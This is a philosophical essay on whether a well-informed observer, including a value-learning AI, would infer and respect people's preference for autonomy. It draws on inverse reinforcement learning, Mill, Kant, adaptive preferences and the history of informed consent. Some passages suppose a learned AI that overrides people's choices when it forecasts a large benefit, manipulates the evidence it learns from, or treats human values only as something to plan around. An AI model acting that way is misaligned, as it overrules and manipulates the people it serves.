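# Whether a preference for autonomy is self-evident to a well-informed observer of human life

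## What the disagreement is about

Autonomy is governing oneself: deciding and acting on one's own judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), it is a fairly modern idea in the West as a basic moral and political value. It now comes up wherever one person can decide for another, in hospitals and schools as well as in law. It also comes up in computer science, where some researchers want to build machines that infer what people want from evidence, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer fixed in advance. This approach is called value learning. The disagreement is about whether such a machine, if it studied human life closely enough, would infer that people like to run their own lives, and whether it would then let them. Some writers think it plainly would. Others think it could miss the preference, misread it,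 or identify it correctly and still override it, so its designers have to build in respect for autonomy.

The same question arises without any machine. Suppose a woman of eighty does her household accounts on paper every Sunday. It takes her all afternoon, and she usually makes a mistake. Her nephew, who visits on Sundays, could finish them in ten minutes. Should he do them for her or leave them to her? Most people would want to know more about her before answering. She may enjoy the sums, or she may hate them and be too proud to say so. A relative who once handled her money may have cheated her. The nephew can draw on years of knowing her, while a machine in his place would have records of what she and other people have done, said and written.

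### Three claims that come apart

Anyone who thinks the nephew can simply see that he should let her act without interfering relies on three claims. The first is that people prefer autonomy, meaning that they want to decide or act for themselves. The second is that a well-informed observer would discover this preference. Such an observer is a person or machine with ample evidence of human life but no value for autonomy supplied beforehand, since otherwise the observer would only be finding what somebody had put there. The third is that respect for autonomy follows once the observer knows of the preference.

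The aunt may care a great deal about her accounts and still hand them over whenever the nephew offers, because refusing him feels rude. An observer who only counts the Sundays she hands them over will misjudge her, even though she does prefer autonomy. An observer can also discover her preference without respecting it, as a swindler may know that she likes to feel in charge and exploit that. A commenter in the forum thread *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil* applies the point to machines, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent system with its own goals would almost certainly learn human values but treat them only as something to plan around.

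The philosopher Henry Sidgwick also distinguished the preference for autonomy from the principle of respecting it. In *Methods of Ethics*, he called freedom "an object of keen and general desire" but denied that it could be the fundamental notion of a theory of law. People might be owed respect for their autonomy even if they had no preference for it. On Kant's view, people owe one another respect because they can govern themselves. Mill reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to what is good for people.

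For a machine, the word "follows" can also mean "happens automatically". If engineers build a system to satisfy whatever preferences it finds, the system will add a preference for autonomy to its objective once it finds one, without any moral argument. But it will add that preference alongside every other, and a large part of the dispute is whether this amounts to respect.

### Choice, ability and freedom from manipulation

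The word "autonomy" covers several things that a helper can affect separately. In *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, Davradou and Wood (2000) summarise the philosopher Joseph Raz's three conditions for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. In the aunt's case, these correspond to whether she can do the accounts, whether she can choose who does them, and whether she can decide without someone pressuring or manipulating her.

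Suppose she asks the nephew to take over the accounts. If he agrees, he respects her choice, but after a year she may no longer be able to do them, and so would have less real chance of taking them back. If he refuses in order to keep her in practice, he protects her ability but overrules her choice. This is a small case of paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing a person's choice for that person's own good. Or he could leave the decision to her but tell her exaggerated stories about pensioners and tax fines until she begs him to take the papers away. She would formally keep the choice but lose her freedom from manipulation. So knowing that people want autonomy isn't enough for the nephew to decide what to do.

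These senses also differ in how easily an observer could track them. An observer can see who does the accounts on any Sunday, but a loss of ability takes months to show. Manipulation may never show in behaviour, because an aunt whom someone has skilfully frightened acts much like one who has changed her mind. This matters because philosophers usually distinguish autonomy from freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, freedom concerns whether a person can act without constraint, while autonomy concerns whether the desires behind the act are the person's own. On an influential family of theories, a desire is one's own if one would endorse it on reflection. Critics reply that oppression or manipulation can distort the reflection as well. An observer who asked the aunt whether she was really content would face this problem, since the manipulation might also have shaped her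 answer.

### What "self-evident" could mean

In ethics, "self-evident" has a technical use, stricter than the everyday one. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right*, held that certain principles of duty are self-evident in the way mathematical axioms are. He meant that a mature person who gives them enough attention finds each one "evident without any need of proof, or of evidence beyond itself," not that infants see them or that anybody sees them at first glance. Robert Audi later defined a truth as self-evident if understanding it adequately is enough to justify believing it, a definition Bedke sets out in *Intuitionism in Ethics*. *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding* (2016) argues that understanding cannot justify the belief and that the justification comes from intuition instead.

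In this strict sense, neither the claim about people nor the claim about discovery can be self-evident. They concern what human beings happen to want and what an observer would happen to notice, and somebody could understand them fully without knowing whether they were true. Bedke draws a comparison with the fact that a heavy object falls when dropped, which is obvious because everyone knows it, but is not self-evident. The claim about respect can be put as a moral principle, so it is a candidate for self-evidence.

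Sidgwick applied a similar test. He required an apparently self-evident proposition to have clear terms, to hold up under reflection careful enough to rule out mere impulse or habit, to be consistent with other such propositions, and to face no unresolved disagreement from minds as good as one's own. Earlier in the same book, he had considered the principle that people owe one another freedom from interference and, apart from contracts, nothing else. It attracted him, but he could not call it self-evident. He pointed out that nobody applies it to children, on the ground that they do better when others decide for them, and that it isn't intuitively certain that the same reasoning fails for most adults. He also found the word "freedom" ambiguous.

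That principle is much stronger than "respect people's autonomy", and a modest version might have a better claim to be self-evident. Still, the propositions Sidgwick accepted as self-evident were very abstract, such as that one ought not to prefer one's own lesser good to another person's greater good. Ross's list of basic duties, which he did not present as complete, includes keeping promises and not injuring others but has no separate entry for respecting autonomy.

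People who call the preference self-evident probably mean, more loosely, that it is plain from experience, as it is to anyone who has tried to dress a two-year-old. But what is obvious depends on whose experience it is, as Bedke notes, and a machine has had no childhood to draw on. Sidgwick also warned that constant repetition gives opinions a false look of self-evidence, and that "Whatever we desire we are apt to pronounce desirable". Someone might slide from the claim about people to the claim about respect in this way.

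The preference could also be self-evident in a statistical sense, meaning that an observer who starts out ignorant of it could infer it from the evidence with high confidence. This sense matters most for value learning, and whether it holds depends on how the inference works.

### How a machine infers what someone wants

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward, a number that goes up when things go well, and the machine learns by trial and error which behaviour produces the most of it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine starts from behaviour and infers the reward that the behaviour seems to be aimed at. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), for the case where the observed behaviour is optimal. One practical advantage is that some goals are easier to show than to write down. In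 *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Ng gave the example of driving, where an expert can demonstrate the right balance of speed, safety and comfort.

People don't behave optimally, so the learner needs a model of how they choose. The most common one, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, makes the probability of an option c proportional to an exponential of its expected value:

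P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here U(c) is the value of option c to the person, E marks an average over uncertain outcomes, and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and approaches always picking the best option as β grows without limit.

Suppose the aunt can keep the accounts or hand them over, and keeping them is worth one unit more to her. With β = 1 the model predicts that she keeps them about 73 per cent of the time, and with β = 3 about 95 per cent. The learner has to work backwards from her choices. If she keeps them on nine Sundays out of ten, the odds are nine to one, so β times the difference in value must be about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of nine). The learner can infer only this product from her choices, so it can't distinguish a strong preference followed carelessly from a mild one followed carefully. Other evidence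 can help separate them, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations is not enough, even to rule out the absurd hypothesis that a person systematically chooses what they like least.

The problem is worse if the learner cannot represent what she cares about. Abbeel and Ng's method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the machine learns the weights. Suppose the features are accuracy and time saved, and the designers assume that people want more of both. Both features favour letting the nephew do the accounts. No setting of the weights then makes her keeping the accounts more likely than not, so the best fit to her nine Sundays is that she is indifferent or choosing at random. If the designers allow negative weights, the learner can fit the record by inferring that she likes errors. It cannot infer that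 she wants to do the accounts herself. Researchers call the set of preferences a learner can infer its hypothesis space, and no amount of evidence will lead it to a preference outside that space.

Even once the right feature has been identified, the aunt's choices alone don't show why she wants to keep the accounts. Philosophers distinguish valuing a thing instrumentally, for what it brings, from valuing it terminally, for itself. If she does the sums because she distrusts her nephew's arithmetic, her preference is instrumental, and a flawless accountant would remove her reason for it. If she wants to manage her own money whatever the alternative, her preference is terminal. The two can look identical for years, until a helper arrives who is better at everything. Sidgwick thought freedom made people happy both in itself and by letting them satisfy their impulses, so a real aunt may well have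 both kinds of preference.

### A good to weigh or a limit on action

Suppose the learner gets all this right and knows how much the aunt values deciding for herself. It could treat her autonomy as one good among others and choose the act with the highest sum of benefit and weighted autonomy. Or it could treat her autonomy as a limit and choose the most beneficial act that doesn't override her decision.

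A helper can weigh a person's autonomy against the harm she might suffer, or treat it as a limit on what the helper may do. Either approach lets her make a five-pound mistake, but they differ when the mistake would cost her the house. If autonomy has only a finite weight, the helper will override her decision when the loss is large enough. If autonomy is a limit, the helper may warn her, argue with her and offer help, but must then let her decide. A limit may therefore let her lose the house, while weighing gives a helper that is confident in its own forecasts of harm many occasions to step in.

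A limit that protects people's choices also has to specify when it applies. Sidgwick argued that once a principle of non-interference makes an exception for children, the only workable criterion is whether people can provide for themselves better than others would provide for them, which makes the principle an application of the wider principle of promoting well-being. He also asked whether people may use their freedom to contract into slavery. A limit that protects the aunt's choices has to settle a milder version of this question when she offers to sign over control of her money for good.

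Ross takes a position in between. He thought duties can be weighed against one another, but he recognised no formula for doing so. We can only form a considered opinion about which duty is more pressing in the circumstances.

This question is separate from the one about learning. A programmer could set a weight by hand, and a learner might infer a limit by watching people who refuse to give up a decision whatever they are offered. The second case fits the standard choice model poorly, because a person who refuses every offer looks like someone who places an unbounded value on one thing.

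### The two positions

The learning view holds that a machine that observes what people value will learn to respect their autonomy. There is plenty of evidence to learn from, since people refuse help, resent advice, leave home, and write laws and novels about not being told what to do. On this view, a machine that could miss all this would be too poor a learner to trust with anything else, even with a rule about autonomy added. A good learner would also pick up the exceptions. For example, an aunt might want her accounts left alone but be glad to have somebody deal with the boiler. A rule written in advance will be cruder and will press autonomy on people where they don't want it. The machine also may not need a special concept of autonomy. One commenter on *A sketch of a value learning sovereign*, an Alignment Forum post, observes that people avoid locking in their present goals, so any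 model of their preferences good enough to reproduce their behaviour will avoid it too. Stuart Russell's later picture of a machine that leaves people to tie their own shoelaces is close to this view.

The specification view holds that designers must state respect for autonomy explicitly, as a rule or as a separate term in the objective. Its defenders can grant that people want autonomy and that a perfect learner would discover this, but they worry about imperfect learners, which act on what they have inferred so far. If the machine also has to infer respect for autonomy, the error that makes it dangerous may remove the protection against that danger. A machine that influences people also shapes the evidence it learns from. If the nephew can talk his aunt into anything, her agreement is very weak evidence of what she wanted. Even a machine that has learned the preference correctly may override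 it whenever the forecast benefit is large enough. Defenders of the view therefore want the protection in place before the learning starts, and accept that a written rule will sometimes fit a particular person badly.

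## Mill and Kant on whether wanting freedom shows that it should be respected

The dispute predates machine learning. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, thought that people's desires are the only evidence of what is good for them, and that they want freedom very much. His position looks like the learning view, though it doesn't involve a machine. Immanuel Kant, writing in Prussia in the 1780s, thought that no amount of evidence about people's wants could establish a moral principle. But Mill also gave some of the best reasons for distrusting an observer of human life, and what Kant called autonomy is different from what the aunt wants when she keeps her accounts.

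### Mill's argument from desire

Mill was a utilitarian. He held that actions are right insofar as they tend to promote happiness, meaning pleasure and the absence of pain. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he concedes that nobody can prove, in the ordinary sense, that happiness or any other ultimate end is good. But he argues that just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, "the sole evidence" that something is desirable is that people do desire it. Each person desires his or her own happiness, so Mill concludes that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is a good to everybody taken together.

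People plainly want things besides happiness, and Mill has to explain this. He argues that something people first want as a means to happiness can become part of it. Money is originally worth only what it will buy, yet some people come to want it more than anything they could buy with it. He says something similar about power, fame and virtue. Elsewhere he calls personal independence an element of happiness, so the same explanation would fit freedom. If it does, an instrumental preference for freedom can become a terminal one over a lifetime. The aunt may have started doing her own accounts at fifty because a relative was cheating her, and still want to do them at eighty even if her relatives are honest.

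Mill's account of habit makes it harder to infer what people want from what they do. He says that people go on doing from habit what they no longer desire, or desire it only because they are used to doing it, and that habit gives no presumption that its result is good in itself. Someone who has spent thirty years of Sundays with the account book might strongly prefer to do so or might only be following a routine.

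Mill also needs more than desire to show which pleasures are worth more, so in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* he relies on the verdict of competent judges. Of two pleasures, the more valuable is the one that all or almost all people with experience of both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any sense of moral obligation to prefer it. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is superior in quality. Where the judges disagree, the majority decides. Mill reports that people who know both kinds of life prefer the one that uses their higher faculties, even though it brings more discontent. He says the contented fool disagrees because he has experienced only his own kind of life.

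Mill considers love of liberty and personal independence as one explanation for why the judges refuse to sink to a lower kind of life. He also considers pride and love of power or excitement, but settles on a sense of dignity. At this point he is comparing intellectual pleasures with bodily ones, so the test doesn't yet show that people prefer a free life to a dependent one.

In his later book *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill argues directly that people want to have the choice, and want it for more than what it brings. After food and clothing, he writes, freedom is "the first and strongest want of human nature." He asks his male reader to remember leaving boyhood and the control of even loving elders, and to consider whether he felt twice as much alive. He also imagines a grown man whose affairs a tutor manages impeccably. The man would still resent it, mainly because he was excluded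 from the decisions, whatever the results. Mill thinks the citizen of a free country would likewise refuse to trade self-government for skilful administration.

### Whether Mill's books fit together

Ten years earlier, Mill had written something that sounds like the opposite. The third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) defends individuality, which means forming one's own character and living by one's own judgement. Mill says the greatest obstacle is "the indifference of persons in general to the end itself." In his account, people ask what suits their position, or what others with their income usually do. It does not occur to them to have an inclination that departs from custom, so they aren't even suppressing one. He then addresses readers who do not desire liberty and would not use it, and tries to persuade them that they gain when other people use it.

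Widespread indifference to individuality is a difficulty for the argument from desire. If desire is the only evidence that a thing is desirable, this indifference looks like evidence that individuality isn't desirable.

Part of the conflict disappears because the two works describe different wants. *The Subjection of Women* is mostly about freedom from somebody else's authority, while this chapter of *On Liberty* is about having tastes and plans of one's own. A man could refuse a guardian because he wants to make his own choices, and still choose to dress, marry and vote like his neighbours. Mill also thought that people judge other people's freedom by a much stricter standard than their own. When others complain that they have no say, a man asks what harm they have suffered, and stops listening if they can't point to any. So some of the indifference to freedom may be indifference to other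 people's freedom rather than one's own.

Mill's argument must still account for people who do not desire liberty for themselves. The best way to do this is to apply his test of competent judges to freedom. On this reading, Mill claims that people who have lived both under another person's control and under their own prefer their own. The indifferent majority is not evidence against this claim because it has never properly tried the alternative. *On Liberty* supports this reading, since Mill argues there that people develop judgement and desire only by making choices, and that someone who merely follows custom makes none. *Utilitarianism* also supports it, calling the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" that dies in most young people for lack of exercise. The memory of leaving boyhood is so useful to Mill because nearly every adult man has lived both under another's control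 and under his own.

The reconciliation has weak points. A boy who leaves home also gains money, strength and other people's respect, so his happy memory doesn't isolate the value of freedom. He has also moved only from dependence to freedom. Better evidence would include people who move the other way, such as a widower who hands his finances to his daughter or an adult who joins a monastery, and some of these people like it. Mill says that people who begin with high enthusiasms and later sink into indolence had lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they chose the lower. That may be true of some of them. But if he said it of everyone who chose dependence, he would disqualify every judge who preferred it, and the test couldn't show whether freedom is better.

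Mill says that a person of higher faculties will not envy a less conscious creature its contentment. But Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), reports that the people who have cultivated their reason most, if they are honest, often end up envying those who live closer to instinct, because reason has brought them more hardship than happiness. Both men could be right, since a person can envy someone's life without being willing to swap. But each offers only his own impression of what experienced people think.

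### Contented dependents

Mill's opponents argued from observation that women accepted their husbands' authority without complaint. In the opening chapter of *The Subjection of Women*, Mill first denies this, since thousands of women had just petitioned Parliament for the vote. His more interesting reply concerns the women who said nothing.

Some women were hiding what they wanted. A wife lived under her husband's eye, depended on him for nearly everything, and was likely to be treated worse if she complained of ill-treatment. Mill describes her position as "a chronic state of bribery and intimidation combined." He adds that even people who dare to complain object at first to abuses of power, not to the power itself. When Simon de Montfort summoned commoners to Parliament in the thirteenth century, they wanted relief from arbitrary taxes and brutal royal officers, and did not think of asking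 for control of the government. An observer going by their demands would have concluded that they wanted to be ruled less harshly.

Other women may really have been content. Mill says that men wanted willing wives, so they used the whole force of education to produce them. Girls learned from their earliest years that a good woman submits and lives for others, and a woman could usually get social standing only through a man. Mill asks how someone brought up like this, and satisfied with it, could appreciate the value of depending on herself.

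Philosophers now call such contentment an adaptive preference, meaning a preference formed because a person has few options. Jon Elster gave the idea its best-known treatment in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In Elster's account, the person does not notice the adjustment, unlike a Stoic who deliberately trains herself to want only what she can have. He also distinguishes adaptation from learning, because an adaptive preference tends to change again when the options do. Someone who has lived in both the country and the city and has come to prefer the city will probably still prefer it if she has to move back to the country.

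Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poor women in India in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One of her examples is a group of women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had shown no anger about their situation, since they knew no other way of living, until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. They then began to make demands. Nussbaum concluded that a person's satisfaction with her life is a poor measure of whether that life is good.

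An observer needs to correct for hidden preferences and adapted ones in different ways. As an example of a hidden preference, suppose a wife lets her husband decide ninety-nine times in a hundred. On the exponential choice model with β = 1, the observer infers that deferring is worth about 4.6 units more to her than deciding (the natural logarithm of 99). Now suppose that he responds to defiance with rage or blows, which make deciding worth 6 units less to her. Apart from the reprisal, deciding for herself must then be worth about 1.4 units more to her than deferring. An observer who doesn't know about the reprisals will wrongly conclude that she likes to obey.

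If there are no reprisals and her upbringing has made her want to defer, 4.6 is a correct estimate of her present preference. But it doesn't show what she would want if she had grown up with choices, and neither would data from another thousand households like hers. Mill makes this point about male authority as a whole, arguing that experience cannot decide between two arrangements when people have lived under only one.

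The observer may also misread the rest of her behaviour. Mill thought that people who cannot have liberty seek power over others instead, and he explained women's interest in dress and display this way. He gives no evidence for this, and the part about dress seems doubtful. But if people ever do seek power for this reason, an observer would see that she likes managing her children's marriages but not that she wants to manage her own affairs and can't.

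Mill thought that even close observation could reveal little. A husband had the best opportunity to study a woman's character but usually learned very little, because someone who looks up to another person shows the side that person likes to see. Mill compared husbands to fathers, who often don't know things about their sons that the sons' friends all know. Women's books were not much better as evidence, since a woman's literary success depended on men. Any observer whose evidence comes from people under somebody's power has this problem, and it is worse if the power belongs to the observer.

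Mill's remedy was a science of how circumstances form character. An investigator would subtract everything that education and surroundings could explain, and call only the remainder natural. Nobody had that science, so he concluded that nobody was entitled to a definite opinion about natural differences between the sexes. Yet later in the book he assures his male readers that women want freedom just as strongly as men do. It is unclear how he could know this. His best reply is probably that he is refusing to assume a difference that nobody has shown. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who would restrict freedom or treat people unequally. But then his claim about women's desire for freedom is partly a presumption that he brings to the evidence, and a well-informed observer might not share it.

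The idea of adaptive preferences is also easy to abuse. Upbringing partly shapes everyone's preferences, including a preference for independence, and Mill's contemporaries raised boys to be self-willed just as they raised girls to submit. A reformer who attributes wives' contentment to upbringing, but never questions their discontent, has decided the answer in advance. Suppose that the aunt, after thirty years of doing her accounts, hands them over and says she is glad to be rid of them. She has known both conditions, so by Mill's test she is as competent a judge as anyone. If her nephew puts her relief down to lost confidence and keeps bringing the papers back, he overrules her in the name of her own autonomy. Elster's distinction suggests that he could instead offer the accounts back now and then, without pressing her, and see whether her answer changes.

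Nussbaum and Mill both try to avoid deciding whose contentment is genuine. Nussbaum asks governments to secure a list of capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do and be certain things, and leaves people free not to use them. A person with plenty of food may still choose to fast. Mill says that lawmakers don't need to know women's nature. They can remove the barriers and let women find out by trying, and they have no need to forbid women what they cannot do anyway. He would not force independence on anyone either. In *On Liberty*, he allows people of superior insight to point out the way but not to compel others to take it. This is a good answer where people can try something and go back, but it helps less with choices that are hard to reverse or abilities that fade when nobody uses them.

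### Kant's refusal to start from human nature

Mill's difficulties are about getting the right evidence, but Kant thought that even perfect evidence about human wants could not establish a moral law. In his preface, he argues that a moral law must hold with absolute necessity. The command not to lie, for example, binds every rational being, human or not, while facts about human nature hold only of humans and might have been otherwise. So a precept that rests even partly on experience can be a practical rule but never a moral law, however widely it applies.

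Kant gives further reasons in the second section of *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysics of Morals* (an older English title for the same work). He argues that the moral worth of an action lies in its inner principle, which nobody can see. Even when people examine themselves as strictly as they can, they cannot rule out a hidden impulse of self-love. A cool observer may come to doubt whether true virtue exists anywhere. For Kant this doubt doesn't weaken duty, because friends would owe each other sincerity even if there had never been a sincere friend. He also denies that people can get their moral standard from examples, because they must already have a standard to recognize a good example.

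Kant's treatment of happiness shows what he would say about a preference for autonomy. He accepts that every human being wants happiness, and thinks that we can know this without a survey. But he denies that this universal desire produces a moral command. It produces only hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do if they want a certain result. Kant remarks that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are equally good as instructions. A moral command, or categorical imperative, does not depend on wanting any result. If everyone wanted to run their own lives, the nephew could derive good advice from that fact, such as "if you want to please your aunt, leave her the accounts." But if he had no wish to please her, the advice would give him no reason to leave them.

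Kant bases respect instead on what people are able to do. Rational beings can act on principles as well as on impulses, and Kant makes the autonomy of the will, its capacity to give itself the moral law, the supreme principle of morality. He traces false moral principles to heteronomy, in which the will takes its law from something else, such as an object it desires. On his view, a being with this capacity for autonomy has a worth that nobody may trade for other goods, so people must never treat one another merely as means. A borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan treats the lender merely as a means, because she cannot agree to a plan that works only while she doesn't know about it. By the same reasoning, the nephew who frightens his aunt with invented tax fines wrongs her, whether or not she has ever cared who does the sums.

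This argument depends on accepting that rational nature has such worth, and observing people won't convince someone who doubts that it does. But Kant says that people still need judgement sharpened by experience to tell which cases a moral law applies to. The nephew, for example, would have to know his aunt fairly well to tell whether he was reasoning with her or playing on her fears.

Kantian autonomy is also different from personal choice. A will is autonomous in Kant's sense when it acts on principles that it could accept as laws for everybody. The aunt who keeps her accounts because she enjoys arithmetic is acting on an inclination, which isn't wrong but isn't an exercise of Kantian autonomy. She wouldn't lose her capacity for autonomy by giving the papers away, and a person free to follow every whim could still be heteronomous. Kant also thought that people could wrong themselves, for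 example by killing themselves to escape misery or by neglecting their talents. So "respect people's choices" does not follow directly from "respect autonomy", and Kantian critics of machines that satisfy preferences rely on this difference. Kant brings the two closer in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he argues that anyone who wants to benefit another adult must go by that adult's idea of happiness, which is a strong objection to paternalism.

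### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume had raised a related difficulty without relying on Kant's idea of pure reason. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he complained that writers on morality move from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be, without explaining the step. Philosophers usually take him to mean that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. "People want to run their own lives" does not by itself entail "we ought to let them." The argument needs another premise, perhaps that people's wants matter. Most people would accept that premise at once, but they would not have learned it by studying more closely what people want. Hume thought that moral judgement comes from feeling, especially sympathy, so in his view an observer who lacked sympathy could know all about the aunt and be unmoved.

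The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore accused Mill of hiding this step in the word "desirable." "Visible" means "able to be seen," Moore pointed out in *Principia Ethica* (1903), so if people see a thing, it must be visible. But "desirable," in the sense Mill needs, means "worth desiring," and people desire plenty of things that aren't worth desiring. If "desirable" meant only "able to be desired," Mill's premise would be true, but we would learn nothing from it about what is good.

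Mill's defenders reply that he offers desire as evidence and never says that "desirable" means "desired." He opens the chapter by saying that ordinary proof is impossible here. On this reading, people's desires may mislead us about what is desirable, but they may also be the only evidence available. This reading also fits Mill's other arguments. If desires are evidence, it is reasonable to give more weight to the desires of people who have known both freedom and dependence, and to discount those of people who have been threatened or trained. Mill himself says that women had given little testimony about themselves, and that most of it was "suborned."

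The reply answers Moore's point about the word, but it leaves two difficulties. First, Mill ends the chapter by saying that if his account of human desire is true, the principle of utility is proved, which is a stronger claim than fallible evidence can support. Second, even if the aunt's desire is excellent evidence that freedom is good for her, the nephew still needs a reason to care about her good. Mill tries to supply one by adding everybody's happiness together and calling the total a good to everybody. Sidgwick objected that when each person desires a separate part of the general happiness, it doesn't follow that anyone desires the whole. To supply the missing reason, he relied on one of his self-evident principles, the one about another person's greater good, which he did not try to derive from what people desire.

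### Which claims each philosopher supports

Mill supports the claim that people prefer autonomy, at least if they have known both freedom and dependence. But on his account, an observer of contented dependents would probably misjudge what people prefer, and would do better only once people had tried the alternatives and could speak without fear. He thinks the preference implies that freedom should be respected, given the utilitarian premise that everyone's happiness counts. In principle, that makes freedom one good to weigh among others, though in *On Liberty* he treats a person's freedom in matters that concern only that person as close to a limit on what others may do.

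Kant holds that people owe one another respect, and denies that this follows from anything they happen to want. His view therefore doesn't depend on whether people prefer autonomy or whether an observer would discover that they do. Elster and Nussbaum are mainly relevant to whether an observer would discover this preference, because they show how a sincere preference can mislead someone who takes it at face value. Hume and Moore object to inferring what anyone should do from what people want, without disputing that people prefer autonomy or that an observer would discover it. The inference can still succeed if someone supplies the missing premise and defends it.

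## Doctors, patients and the rule of informed consent

Doctors are a fairer test of whether an observer would discover a preference for autonomy than the husbands Mill described, who had something to gain from believing that their wives were content. Doctors watch many people face serious choices, and most of them want to help. Yet around 1960, most American doctors did not tell patients that they had cancer. Neither side in the dispute about value learning argues from this history. The comparison is also imperfect, because doctors brought professional values to their work, while the well-informed observer starts out placing no value on autonomy.

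### What doctors told patients with cancer

In 1961, Donald Oken published a survey of 219 Chicago doctors, 90 per cent of whom said they generally did not tell patients of a cancer diagnosis. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients*, an article about Saudi Arabia that also covers the Western history, cites this survey and two earlier ones. In 1953, 31 per cent of 442 Philadelphia doctors said they always told patients the details, and in 1960, 16 per cent of 5,000 doctors said they always told patients. The three figures don't establish a trend, because a doctor who doesn't always tell patients may still tell them often.

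The public was more in favour of telling patients than doctors were. In a 1948 survey for the American Cancer Society, interviewers asked 1,244 adults whether a doctor who finds that a person has cancer should tell that person, and 63 per cent gave a clear yes. Repeat surveys found 64 per cent in 1955 and 60 per cent in 1962. The article describes the public's attitude as not so different from the doctors', but this seems to understate the difference, since about nine in ten Chicago doctors generally didn't tell patients.

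Doctors' attitudes later changed. Novack, Plumer and colleagues gave Oken's questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital (*Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, 1979). Of the 264 who replied, 97 per cent preferred to tell patients they had cancer. Even if everyone who didn't reply had opposed telling, about 37 per cent of the staff would have favoured it. But the two surveys covered different doctors in different places, so they don't show how many individuals changed their policy.

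Both groups gave clinical experience as the main reason for their policy, though the policies were opposite and less than twenty years apart. Cancer treatment had improved, so the later doctors may have had better news to give. But Mill's point about experience of only one arrangement also applies. A doctor who never told patients their diagnosis had very little experience of how informed patients behaved, and the later doctors may have had as little experience of uninformed ones. The later doctors also reported being less likely than Oken's doctors to change their policy or let research sway them.

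Doctors gave other reasons for silence. Lipkin, in *On Telling Patients the Truth*, argued that a doctor often cannot convey accurate information, because patients rarely know how the body works and anxiety makes them hear selectively. According to *Informed Consent and the Family Physician* (1981), many doctors feared patients would refuse a treatment once they knew its risks. The same article cites a study of 100 patients facing an endoscopy, in which 64 per cent said full disclosure had helped them decide whether to have the procedure.

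Families also often influence the decision. *Cancer physicians' attitude towards treatment of the elderly cancer patient*, a more recent survey of cancer doctors in an Asian country, found that only 9 per cent would give the diagnosis directly to an older patient, compared with 61 per cent for a younger one. When asked for their main reasons for not telling the patient, 84 per cent chose the family's wishes, 55 per cent the patient's inability to accept the news, and 42 per cent the patient's inability to understand it.

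### How consent became a duty

American law already required doctors to get a patient's agreement before operating. A New York court had held in 1914 that an adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body." A surgeon who operated without agreement committed battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without permission. But a patient could agree to an operation while knowing almost nothing about its dangers.

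According to LSU Law's *Informed Consent*, lawyers traditionally date the change to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* (1957). Martin Salgo had cramps in his legs, and his surgeon suspected a blocked aorta. The surgeon told him his condition was serious but did not explain all the possibilities of the proposed procedures. Another doctor injected dye into Salgo's aorta for an X-ray, and the next morning Salgo woke with his legs permanently paralysed. The court overturned the jury's award to him because the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly about negligence. But the decision became known for recognising that a doctor could be liable for withholding important information even after explaining what the procedure was.

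*Salgo* left doctors considerable freedom in deciding what to tell patients. Later judges cited it both for a duty of "full" disclosure and for the idea that doctors have some discretion to withhold information. In *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), the Supreme Court of California noted that almost every American jurisdiction that had considered the question measured the duty by what doctors in the community normally disclosed. Under that standard, doctors could lawfully withhold information if other doctors in their community normally withheld it too.

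The D.C. Circuit rejected this standard in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury was a nineteen-year-old clerk with back pain when Dr William Spence recommended removing part of a vertebra. Canterbury neither objected nor asked what the operation involved. His mother asked whether it was serious, and Spence replied that it was no more serious than any other operation. The day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. The doctors could not agree on the cause, but Spence testified that about one per cent of these operations lead to paralysis. He thought it bad practice to tell patients this, because it might deter them from surgery they needed or upset them enough to spoil the result.

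The appeal judges ordered a new trial and held that a doctor must disclose the dangers of a treatment, the alternatives, and what is likely to happen without treatment, as far as these are material to the patient's decision. A risk is material if a reasonable person would probably consider it significant in the patient's position, as the doctor knows or should know it. Both likelihood and severity count, so a very small chance of death or serious disability can be material.

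The judges also required doctors to volunteer this information. They gave good reasons not to treat silence as lack of interest. A patient may be ignorant, confused, frightened by the hospital, overawed by the doctor or ashamed to ask. An observer who judged by Canterbury's behaviour before the operation would have found no sign that he wanted to know about the risk of paralysis.

They allowed two exceptions. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, and may withhold information when disclosing it would seriously harm the patient or make a rational decision impossible. But the doctor may not withhold it merely because the patient might refuse a treatment the doctor thinks necessary. That ruled out the first of Spence's two reasons and left a jury to assess the second.

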